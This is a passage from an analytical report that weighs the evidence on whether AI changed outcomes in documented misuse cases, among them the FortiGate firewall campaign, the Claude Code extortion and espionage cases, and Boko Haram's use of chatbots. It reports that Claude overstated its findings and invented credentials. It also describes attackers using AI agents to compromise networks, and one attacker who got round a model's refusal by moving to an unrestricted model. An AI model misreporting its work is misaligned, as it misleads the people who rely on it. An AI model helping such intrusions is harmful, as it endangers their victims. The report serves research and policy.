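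If the detector flags 48% of files that contain AI-written code and 1% of files that don't, as in the test, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 48. It would raise a 0.30 probability that a file contains AI-written code to 0.95. If the detector doesn't flag the file, the ratio is 0.52/0.99, and the probability falls only to 0.18. The detector is therefore what process tracing calls a smoking-gun test, since a flag is strong evidence of AI use but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

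These figures are for a single file, and an attacker may leave hundreds. If each human-written file has an independent 0.8% chance of being falsely flagged, 200 such files have an 80% chance of producing at least one false flag. Identifying which lines AI wrote is even riskier, because the line-level version wrongly flagged about 17% of lines in the older code. Detection also relies heavily on programmers' comments, which finished malware often lacks. Without them, one version's detection rate fell from 47% to 21%. Xu and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what to expect in practice.

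Detectors may also fail outside the conditions of their original tests. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) found that two dedicated code detectors labelled almost everything as AI-written, including the human solutions. The test covered only 18 programming problems. Its code generators were also several years old, so the result is weaker evidence that the detectors failed because of their age. *AICD Bench* (2026) criticises most evaluations for testing detectors on data much like their training data.

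A detector's flag doesn't show how much the AI contributed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests on human-written research abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 64% to 80% of them, and its competitor GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. A fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct the grammar in his own letter could therefore look like one who relied on AI for everything. The detectors also missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts that software had reworked to seem human.

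In real cases, false alarms are easier to measure than misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed that detectors had low false-positive rates on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. It couldn't estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. Investigators have the same problem with scam letters and malware.

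Even a perfect detector would establish only that someone used AI. Suppose an analyst gives a 0.30 probability that a fraudster needed AI, and a 0.40 probability that he would have used it even if he didn't need it. If he needed it, he certainly used it, so the likelihood ratio for learning that he used it is 1/0.40, or 2.5, which raises the probability that he needed it to 0.52. If AI were so common that 90% of people in his position would use it without needing it, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the probability would rise only to 0.32. As more people use AI for everyday work, finding that an offender used it will be weaker evidence that it made a difference.

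### Testimony and court records

Investigators can ask an offender what he would have done without the AI, which logs can't show. Interviews with former militants provide this kind of evidence about violent attacks. But people are often wrong about what they would have done, and they may have reasons to lie. A defendant may blame the chatbot to seem less responsible, or a hacker may deny using one to seem more skilled. Testimony is more useful when investigators can check it. For example, if the owner says he spent weeks failing to produce convincing accounts, some of the failed drafts should still be on his laptop. Investigators can't get this testimony if the offender dies in the attack, as Livelsberger did.

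Courts can compel people to produce private evidence, including complete chats and the bank's loan file. When liability depends on the but-for test, both sides have a reason to investigate what the offender could have done without the AI. But each side presents the evidence that helps its case, and a settlement may keep the rest out of public view. A lawsuit can also take years, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model the offender used.

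### The interests of those who publish

Much of the public evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed comes from AI developers and security companies, and both have something to gain. A developer's threat report has the same gaps as the logs it summarises, plus whatever the developer left out. Outsiders usually can't check the report against the logs. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

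A developer may play down AI's role, and may also stress that the company stopped the offender in time. Security companies benefit if attackers with AI seem dangerous, because frightened customers buy more protection, and campaigners for regulation benefit too. To account for these interests, an analyst can ask whether the publisher of a statement would have said the same thing if the rival explanation were true.

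Suppose the chatbot's developer says that the owner received only public information. Using invented figures, the probability of the developer saying this might be 0.90 if the owner didn't need the AI and 0.70 if he did, because he may have been unable to find or use public information on his own. The developer is likely to say this in either case, so the statement lowers the probability that the owner needed the AI only from 0.30 to 0.25 (a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.90, or 0.78).

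A developer's admission that its model made the fraud possible would be stronger evidence, because it seems to go against the developer's interests. If the probability of such an admission is 0.20 when the fraudster needed the AI and 0.02 when he didn't, the ratio is 10, and the probability that he needed it rises to 0.81. But developers also like to look capable and vigilant, and reporting that they caught someone misusing a powerful model can help them do so. If this raises the 0.02 to 0.10, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability that he needed the AI falls to 0.46.

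The same question helps separate a publisher's conclusions from the details it reports. Talos concludes that AI "significantly expanded" the practical reach of the man who ran the bulk-mail operation. It also advises companies to start exploring AI agents for their own defence, so it might have reached the same conclusion even if he could easily have hired a programmer. But Talos also reports that the AI spent much of its time repairing faults it had introduced, and that the recovered chats didn't link AI to the mining tools. A company that wanted only to exaggerate AI's role would probably have left these details out, so they deserve more weight than the conclusion.

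This method can't correct for cases that nobody publishes. A security company has little reason to write about an attack in which AI was irrelevant, so the published cases probably make AI look more important than it usually is.

### What incident reports should record

Better reporting could fill some of these gaps, but public databases currently don't. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that most entries in the AI Incident Database contain only basic facts.

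Ezell and colleagues propose that reports on AI agents include the exact model version, the tools the agent could use, and activity logs with sensitive details removed. Developers would keep the complete logs, including prompts, outputs, reasoning and timestamps, and give them to investigators on request. They would also record changes to the system and, in severe cases, let investigators rerun the incident on the same version. For misuse, this access would help with two of the comparison baselines. An investigator could give the owner's questions to an older model to see whether its answers were worse, or check how often the same model refused. Rerunning the model still wouldn't show what the owner would have done next.

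The proposal is mainly a way to find out why an agent behaved as it did, so it covers the AI's part in the chain of events much better than the offender's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several reporting templates and finds that they treat causes very differently. The European Commission's template has a field for the "likely cause", while the OECD's has one for whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The paper's own template has a field for suspected contributing factors, with "user behaviour" as one option, but none for what would have happened without the AI.

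The new American state laws leave the same gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues list the four types:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury.
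- Harm from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition. Misuse by an ordinary customer would normally qualify only as the second type, and only if the harm was catastrophic. The loan fraud and the Las Vegas explosion would both be far too small to qualify. If an incident does qualify, the developer has to judge whether harm resulted from the risk, but the definition doesn't require it to consider what the offender would have done with a competitor's model or a search engine.

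Even a willing developer also couldn't supply all the evidence a causal verdict needs. It has the chats, but the police have the laptop and the bank has the loan file. Sidhu and colleagues recommend an initial report, then later ones as more information emerges, which would give investigators and victims time to contribute. For misuse, the later reports should record what the offender had tried before using the AI, what other help he had used or could have found, and which parts of the AI's output appear in what he did. Sidhu and colleagues' template lets reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. The misuse entries also need a "not investigated" option, so that readers don't assume someone looked and found nothing.

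## Did AI change the outcome in documented cyberattacks?

In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries and left plans, code and victims' data on a server anyone could access. This is one of the best-documented cases of AI misuse, though the files cover the attacker's side much better than the victims'.

The firewalls were FortiGates, which Fortinet sells to control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February, according to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on them, so they did not need a flaw in the firewalls. Each firewall's settings file contained more passwords and a description of the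 network behind it, and the attacker used these to enter some of the networks. At several organisations they took the complete database of account credentials. They also tried to reach backup servers, possibly to prepare for ransomware.

### The claim and two rivals

AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. It concludes that AI let an individual or small group operate at a scale that would previously have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team". This claim of causal uplift implicitly compares the attackers with the same people working without AI.

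One rival explanation is that the firewalls were so poorly protected that anyone could have breached them. Another is that existing open-source tools would have been enough without AI.

AWS accepts much of the first rival explanation, saying that the campaign succeeded because of exposed management pages and weak passwords, and that AI helped the attacker exploit these at scale. Both can be true, because a weak password explains why one break-in worked but not how one person managed 600. To challenge AWS's claim about AI, someone would have to show that *this attacker* would have reached about as many firewalls without it, which is much harder than showing that anyone could have broken into one.

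### What the attacker's files can test

If AI changed the outcome, the attacker must have used it during the campaign. The claim easily passes this hoop test. The server held AI-generated attack plans that included time estimates and expected success rates, and AWS found that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers. CyberInsider reports that an independent researcher found more than 1,400 files on what appears to be the same campaign's server, including cached prompts and task results in folders named after Claude. AWS also points to stylistic signs that AI wrote the code. Such signs can mislead, but the conclusion barely relies on them given the other evidence.

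The files also show that the attacker used AI in the attacks. In one set of logs, a program worked through 2,516 targets in 106 countries. It took each firewall's settings file, tried to connect to the network behind the firewall, and sent what it found to Claude and DeepSeek, which ranked the targets and proposed next steps.

The models received this information after the attacker had the firewall's settings, so their analysis can't have helped with the break-ins that make up AWS's figure of 600. To judge whether AI helped with those, the analyst has to look at earlier contributions, such as the scripts for managing mass internet scans, which AWS says AI probably wrote.

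AWS says that so many custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. That used to be a good inference, because attackers had little reason to pay programmers for tools they didn't need. With AI, a new tool takes a few minutes to make, so an attacker may ask for dozens without needing them. Suppose the chance of finding this many tools is 0.90 if the attacker needed AI to reach this scale and 0.60 if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so finding the tools raises the probability that the attacker needed AI from 0.50 to only 0.60.

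The attacker's inability to adapt is more useful evidence. They couldn't repair failed attempts or find another way in when conditions differed from the AI's plan. Someone like that probably couldn't have written the scanning and sorting tools alone, so AWS's claim passes a hoop test about existing skill. But this does little to weaken the rival explanation that the attacker could have used open-source tools instead, because running someone else's tools takes less skill than writing them, and AWS says the attacker could run the standard ones.

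The attacker's notes also record repeated failures against better-defended targets, whose owners had fixed the flaws or closed the ports the attacker needed. The attacker usually moved on to easier victims. If AI had given them an expert's abilities, they should have got into at least some of these systems, so this version of the AI explanation fails. The failures don't help decide between AWS's more modest claim and its rivals, because we would expect a weak attacker to fail against strong defences under any of them.

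### Would open-source tools have been enough?

Much of the campaign ran on open-source tools. The attacker's custom program for exploring networks relied on two existing scanners, and AWS describes the tools used inside the networks as well known. The AI-written code mostly connected these tools and organised the results. Whether open-source tools, rather than AI, explain the outcome therefore depends on whether the attacker could have connected them without AI, or found someone else's software that already did.

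FortiBleed, another campaign against the same devices, provides a partial comparison. It targeted more than 430,000 FortiGate firewalls, mostly with conventional software for guessing, capturing and cracking passwords (The Hacker News, 2026). According to SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign*, the attackers compiled more than 86,000 working credentials for devices in 194 countries. Weak passwords were therefore plentiful, and attackers could reach far more than 600 firewalls by largely conventional means.

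But the people behind FortiBleed seem to have been much better engineers. The security company Arctic Wolf described part of their system as "carefully engineered rather than ad-hoc", which fits AWS's view that an attack on this scale normally takes a more skilled team. Investigators also suspect that an AI hacking platform helped with parts of FortiBleed, so it isn't a clean comparison. It does rule out the argument that 600 firewalls are too many to explain without AI. It is still unclear what an unskilled attacker could have done alone.

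Such an attacker might also have bought access. The Hacker News reports that a Russian-speaking seller offered access to thousands of Fortinet devices for $30,000 and doubled the price within hours. The offer shows that a substitute was on sale a few months later, but not that this attacker had the money or would have spent it.

The term "open-source tools" is also ambiguous, since it covers both ordinary scanners and frameworks that let an AI model run them. The Hacker News links one such AI framework to the campaign AWS described, and Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* lists another open-source framework, HexStrike, in the campaign's earlier phase in December 2025. An AI framework could replace the attacker's custom tools, but it still needs a model, so it is no substitute if the baseline is a world in which this attacker had no AI. If the baseline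 removes only one company's model, the attacker already had at least one other provider, so the difference is probably small.

Amazon uses a stricter baseline when it assesses its own models. Its safety framework, quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The framework's critical threshold also concerns help with discovering valuable new vulnerabilities, and this campaign discovered none. So Amazon's investigators can be right that AI replaced a team even though the campaign is far below the threshold.

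### Scale, speed and depth

AI probably increased the scale of the campaign. The attacker apparently couldn't have built the tools alone, and the tools did the kind of work that lets one person handle hundreds of targets. It seems defensible to estimate a probability of around 0.7 that the attacker would have reached fewer than half as many firewalls without AI. Readers who think the attacker would have found a ready-made scanner would put it lower.

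The answer may be different for a single victim. A company with an exposed firewall and a reused password was at risk from anyone scanning the internet, and the FortiBleed attackers were soon scanning on a huge scale. Many of the 600 victims would probably have lost control of their firewalls within months anyway. AI may therefore have increased what this attacker achieved while only making the break-in happen sooner for many of the victims.

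The evidence on speed is weaker. Six hundred firewalls in 39 days is about 15 a day, which is slow for software that tries passwords automatically. FortiBleed's program checked 1,000 logins at once. If AI saved the attacker time, it probably did so by helping to write the tools, and the dates on the attacker's files might show how much.

There is little sign that AI made the intrusions deeper. AWS calls them shallow, and the attacker got furthest by using standard tools. In at least one case, the main administrator's password was either weak or reused from the firewall. However, AWS also reports that the attacker gave a model the full layout of one victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach systems that their existing tools couldn't. AWS doesn't report the result. If the attacker followed the model's answer and got in, that would be smoking-gun evidence that AI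 deepened that intrusion.

### Testing the comparison with a larger team

AWS's comparison with a larger team is an expert judgement with no control case. The AWS investigators have seen many attacks and may well know how many people such a campaign usually takes, but they don't name an earlier campaign or give the size of its team.

The obvious control is campaigns from before AI coding tools. AWS's claim would be much weaker if lone attackers of similar skill were already breaking into several hundred firewalls in six weeks, and much stronger if campaigns of this size nearly always involved several experienced people. The analyst would have to compare campaigns that took place when similar numbers of devices were exposed, since an attacker with twice as many weak targets may break into twice as many without any help.

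The attacker's server may also contain data for a before-and-after comparison. Investigators could plot successful break-ins by day and mark when each AI-written tool first appeared. A sharp rise just after the scanning tool appeared would support AWS's account, especially if the list of targets hadn't changed. December is of limited use as a baseline without AI, because HexStrike is designed to work with AI models.

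An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could build a closed network of test firewalls, give a realistic share of them weak passwords, and ask people of low-to-medium skill to find as many of the weakly protected ones as possible. One group would have AI, and the other would have only a search engine and open-source tools. The result would still be an average, but researchers would no longer have to guess what such people can do without AI.

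### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

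The report says AI enabled attacks that would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out manually, which is easy to believe. It also makes the stronger claim that a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire criminal team. That claim needs the same kind of comparison as AWS's, but the report doesn't supply one.

The main difficulty in judging what the criminal could have done without AI is that accounts of his skill differ. He gave Claude a file of his preferred methods and his priorities for choosing targets, so he evidently knew something about the work. Jackson and colleagues describe him as having limited technical skills. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, used the case to illustrate what "a sophisticated actor" can now do alone, in an interview that OODA Loop quotes. Without AI, a novice might have stolen nothing, while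 an expert might have robbed five organisations instead of 17.

Anthropic reports that when the criminal's first attempts to hide his software from antivirus programs failed, Claude suggested new techniques. This could help show whether AI changed the outcome, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the next version worked or whether the theft depended on it. Readers can't check the documents printed in the report, including the ransom notes, for traces of Claude's advice, because they are simulations. The report lists the sums the criminal demanded but no payments, so the established outcome is theft and attempted extortion.

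### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

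That percentage is AI's share of the labour, and it doesn't show how much the outcome depended on AI. Anthropic calls the group well resourced and says it apparently passed its access on to additional teams after the first intrusions succeeded. A group with several teams could probably have assigned people to the same break-ins, so it is hard to argue that any one victim would have been safe without AI.

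AI may have increased the number of targets the attackers could pursue at once. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. With ten minutes of review for each four-hour run, one person could in principle supervise 24 runs at once. This is an upper limit, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that didn't work, so people had to check all its findings. Even a much smaller saving would let the same staff attack more organisations.

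Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that human hackers could not have matched the attack's speed, which at its peak was often several requests a second. This is good evidence that a person wasn't typing every instruction, but weak evidence of uplift, because human hackers also use software, and an ordinary scanner can send many requests a second. The right comparison is with a skilled team using its usual tools.

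Outside experts doubted Anthropic's report soon after it appeared. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's independence and played down the human part, and that some suspected marketing. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* also describes independent researchers disputing the claim that the automation was unprecedented. But the critics TechRadar cites accepted that AI tools speed up attacks. They mainly disputed who did the work, and being right about that would not show that the outcome would have been the same without Claude. Even if people did half the work, the group might not have managed the other half without Claude.

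In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) return to the case and acknowledge that dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many techniques as the group did. They argue that the new element was how the group connected the techniques, so that Claude could carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. This answers the objection that the methods were ordinary, but it provides no comparison with the same group working without AI.

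Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, adopted a definition of uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, considering speed, scale and depth. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To measure uplift, an analyst would need to know how long similar intrusions took the same people before they used AI. Because the group is so well known, other victims' records might show that. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI helps a typical attacker.

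### Which hoop tests can readers apply?

The published evidence is good enough to check most of the early steps from AI use to the outcome, but much weaker on what the attackers could have done without AI.

| Hoop test | FortiGate campaign | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers used AI before the outcome | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| They used its work in the attack | Passes | Passes | Passes |
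| The outcome happened | Passes for the break-ins | Passes for the thefts, unknown for payments | Passes for a handful of about 30 targets |
| They lacked the skill or staff to do as much themselves | Probably passes for scale | Unclear, because accounts of his skill conflict | Probably fails for a single break-in, unclear for scale |
| No other source of help would have done as well | Open | Open | Open |

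The last row is unresolved for all three campaigns, partly because of what the investigators could see. Anthropic says it can see only how attackers use Claude, so its records might not show whether the extortionist also used another company's chatbot or hired a programmer. AWS had the attacker's server and could see that the attacker used more than one provider, but the server had no record of options the attacker never tried.

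### How much depended on the attackers' own knowledge

Talos collected logs covering attackers with very different abilities and concludes that prior skill largely determines what someone achieves with AI. One novice had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic, but he didn't understand much of the code and kept returning with faults to fix. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could send the traffic, but Talos describes no confirmed attack. Skilled operators built a system of specialised agents that broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, without human action during the break-ins.

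A French-speaking operator was competent at running attacks but less so at programming, and used AI to turn published research on a known flaw into a system for stealing credentials. His target list had 9,180 addresses, and the recovered output came from 54 of them, or about 0.6 percent. As in the FortiGate campaign, AI seems to have helped him try many targets, most of which apparently yielded nothing.

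Guru and colleagues seem to disagree with Talos about how much skill matters, but both could be right because they looked at different things. Among the 832 accounts, technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of Anthropic's risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Talos looked at what people managed to build and do, although it studied selected cases and didn't calculate a correlation.

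Neither finding shows who gets the most uplift. Suppose a novice can break into no servers without AI and five with it, while an expert goes from 40 to 60. The expert breaks into far more servers with AI and also gains more, 20 compared with five, but the novice gains more in proportion to what they could do before. Talos found that skilled attackers do better with AI than less skilled ones, but this would be expected even if AI helped everyone equally, because skilled attackers also do better without it.

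One of Talos's cases is an example of substitution. A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, but the model he was using refused to help. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, he switched to a model without such restrictions and got what he wanted. His agent later copied the data of more than 1,300 users from one app. The first model's refusal delayed him but didn't prevent the theft. An analyst with only the first company's logs would have seen the refusal and might have counted it as a success for the company's safeguards.

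### Whose AI was it?

In all of these cases the attackers supplied the AI, but it can also belong to the victim. Suppose hackers spend months preparing to rob a cryptocurrency exchange and use a chatbot for some of the work. They then hijack an AI tool that the exchange runs on its own systems and use it in the theft.

"Did AI change the outcome?" therefore has at least two meanings here. It can ask whether the same hackers would have got the same result without the chatbot they used in their preparations. It can also ask whether the result would have been the same if the exchange had not installed its tool, or had given it less access. In this second comparison, the hackers' abilities stay the same but the route open to them changes. A company deciding whether to install a similar tool needs the second comparison.

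The best evidence of whether the hackers needed the tool would be the exchange's records of which systems the tool could reach and which the hackers could already reach without it. Proof that they used the tool wouldn't be enough, because after months of preparation they may have had other routes. If they had access to the systems that held the money, hijacking the tool may only have saved them time. The theft probably depended on the tool if it was the only way from the systems they controlled to the ones they needed.

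## Did chatbots change the outcome in documented violent attacks?

Chatbot advice about a violent attack leaves far less evidence than AI-written code, which usually leaves files on a computer and often lets investigators see whether it ran. Someone reads an answer and then talks, travels, practises or changes a plan, mostly offline. Investigators have to reconstruct those steps from witnesses, physical evidence and whatever part of the chat becomes public.

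The most detailed account of chatbots in armed violence comes from Nigeria, where jihadist groups have fought the state since 2009. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement ended in 2024, according to ADF Magazine.

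### Motorcycles and a trench

The study's most widely reported episode began when a defensive trench stopped fighters from Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), one of the two factions, as they attacked a military base on motorcycles. A former commander told Juelich that the group had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how to do it. They told the chatbot which motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and "it gave us steps on what we have to do", the commander says in Ndagi's (2026) *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says*. Mechanics then worked on the motorcycles and fighters rehearsed the jump. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), 18 of them reportedly died in training and eight mastered it. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former member says, "The next time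 we attacked, we could jump."

If this account is true, the claim that AI helped the riders across passes several hoop tests. The group had already failed at a trench, it asked about that obstacle after the failure, and it then did roughly what it had asked about. The evidence is weakest for adoption, because nobody has published the chatbot's answer to compare with what the mechanics and riders did. As in the loan fraud, the fact that the group failed, asked a chatbot and then succeeded doesn't show that the answer helped.

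The outcome is also unclear. Dexter Ingram, in *The Handler Was the App*, writes that the fighters "took the base". The other accounts end with the crossing. The AI Incident Database provisionally matches the episode to an attack on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, because a news report from the time describes attackers on motorcycles crossing defensive trenches there. That report doesn't mention AI. If the match is right, the base probably didn't fall. According to the state government, as reported in *Governor Zulum Commends Military for Defeating Boko Haram in Kukawa* (Umar, 2024), the attackers crossed the trenches and troops with air support drove them back. The army said that 12 attackers and three soldiers died and that the attackers retreated in disorder, according to Sahara Reporters' *Nigerian Army Confirms Terrorists' Attack On Borno Military Base* (2024).

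The army and the state government both had reasons to play down a defeat, but losing a base would have been hard to hide for long. If the match is wrong, the claim that a base fell depends on the testimony of former fighters.

The army's report that it recovered 40 motorcycles at Kukawa also weakens the match. If only eight riders had mastered the jump, most of the motorcycle force must have crossed some other way or stayed on the far side. The jump could still have mattered if those eight opened a route for everyone else, but no published account says they did.

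### The film, the mechanics and the practice

There are several possible explanations for the crossing. The idea came from the film, so the chatbot didn't invent the tactic. Its answer may still have been useful, because a rider who sees a stunt on screen doesn't necessarily know how to repeat it.

The group's mechanics are a more plausible alternative explanation. They could improve a motorcycle's speed and acceleration, and they may have been able to work out from experience what the jump required. The group's allies might also have been able to help. The Jamestown Foundation's *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* calls motorcycle units uncharacteristic of ISWAP but notes that its counterpart in the Sahel had used them before. Nothing published shows that the Sahelian fighters knew how to jump trenches, though.

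Another interviewee told Juelich, "Trial-and-error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Yet 18 men reportedly died learning this jump by trial and error. If the chatbot's steps had been accurate and complete, fewer of them should have died. The deaths are only weak evidence against the AI explanation, though, because the manoeuvre is dangerous and some men would probably have died even with perfect instructions.

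This evidence does little to settle whether the riders needed AI to get across, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 0.30 probability that they did. The sequence of failure, question, practice and success might have a probability of 0.8 if they needed AI and 0.5 if they didn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The heavy losses in training might have a probability of 0.4 if they needed it and 0.6 if they didn't, a ratio of 0.67. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the analyst's probability only to about 0.31.

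AI could also have changed the outcome by influencing a commander's decision to continue after the first few deaths, which none of these rival explanations covers. If the chatbot's answer convinced the commander that the jump was possible, it may have kept the practice going until eight riders succeeded. In that case, AI changed the outcome even if the mechanics already knew everything the chatbot told them. The group also lost 18 fighters by persisting, and the AI Incident Database lists them among those harmed. Without the chatbot, the group might have given up on the jump and found a less deadly way across, or attacked somewhere else.

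So AI is a plausible contributor to the crossing, but the public evidence doesn't make it probable that the riders needed it.

### Former fighters as witnesses

Juelich had unusually good access to her witnesses. She told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the case for almost a decade, and that getting people to talk took a lot of trust building. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, said her interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. His agreement is useful support for her finding that these groups use AI widely, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped anyone cross a trench.

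Witnesses may misremember the events, most of which date from 2023 and 2024. Published accounts differ on when Juelich interviewed them. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some interviews in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The longer the gap between event and interview, the more time a witness has had to reduce months of failures and small fixes to a story in which someone asks a question and the answer works. A witness who knows that the researcher is interested in AI may also talk more about the chatbot than about the mechanic.

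The way the factions organised their use of AI also makes fighters' accounts harder to assess. HSToday reports that lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions to commanders or members of special AI units, who relayed the answers. A fighter who says "AI told us" may therefore know only that a superior said so. The superior might have added something, or attributed his own idea to AI to give it more authority. An interviewer could reduce this problem by asking each witness whether he saw the question and answer himself.

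The number of news stories about the trench adds nothing to the evidence. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* and the AI Incident Database both took their figures of 18 dead and eight successful from Juelich's report.

Google disputes part of the account. Its spokesman told The New York Times (*How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*) that the company's experts had reviewed the research and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". If that is right, Gemini did not give the fighters a usable answer, so the causal chain is missing a step for Google's model. But the fighters also used other companies' models, and Google would have had good reason to say this even if Gemini had helped them.

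The best corroboration would be the conversation itself. Juelich's interviewees described laptops, accounts and paid subscriptions, so a chatbot developer, or an army unit that seized a laptop, may still have a record of it. A question sent between the two assaults, giving a distance that matches the trench at the base, would be smoking-gun evidence of the request. If Kukawa is the right place, engineers could examine any of the 40 motorcycles that the army kept for signs that the mechanics followed the answer. An unusual modification that appears both in the answer and on the motorcycles would be hard to explain otherwise. For the outcome, there may be drone footage showing how many riders jumped the trench and what they did on the other side, since the army says its drone command supported the troops at Kukawa.

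No single organisation is likely to have all of this. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the information on terrorists' use of AI. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine it. Such a centre could test stories like the one about the trench, which outsiders currently can't check.

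### What else the factions say they gained

Juelich's interviewees credited AI with the jump, and also described using it to troubleshoot weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. HSToday says that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI.

ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* quotes a much stronger-sounding claim that parallel improvements "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks, "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This compares the combined improvements with any one of them alone, not the group with AI with the same group without it, so it is compatible with the more cautious statement.

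One former fighter's account shows how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from that of experience. The group once sent 200 fighters and lost 60. With the help of AI, the fighter said, "we learned that it sometimes makes sense to only send 20". But the commanders might have learned that from the losses alone. If they had begun sending smaller groups before they consulted the chatbot, the AI explanation would fail a hoop test. If similar armed groups without AI kept making the same kind of attack for years despite heavy losses, the AI explanation would look much stronger.

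A former commander also said that AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. The army's damage records could show whether and when the bombs changed, but not easily why, because Islamic State operatives were visiting the camps in the same period to teach the use of AI. Juelich notes that armed groups have long passed weapons skills to each other through such contacts, so a visitor might have brought the knowledge in person.

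Whether a chatbot changed the outcome depends heavily on the baseline. Ndagi reports that the fighters often compared answers from several chatbots, so removing any one company's model would probably have changed little. A refusal by one model might also have changed little. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit, tested more than two dozen leading models on prompts drawn from real cases, and The New York Times reports that they refused fully only 57% of the time. Refusal isn't a realistic baseline for the motorcycle question. Juelich told the news agency AFP that such requests aren't necessarily nefarious, and a safeguard that blocked them would also block many innocent people.

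The remaining comparison is with a world in which the factions had no AI at all. They would still have had their AI teams' members, whom ASIS International numbers at between five and 20 per team. With laptops and an internet connection, a team that size could have spent its days searching the web and asking contacts abroad. Juelich thinks chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions, which older sources lacked. That seems right, and it would have made the teams faster. How much less they would have achieved by searching is unknown. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that what a technology offers depends on how people use it as well as on its own properties. If so, nobody can work out these teams' uplift from the model alone.

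### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a Florida State University student shot seven people on campus, killing two, according to CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence*. Police obtained records of his ChatGPT prompts, so this case, unlike the trench story, has dated written evidence of what the attacker asked.

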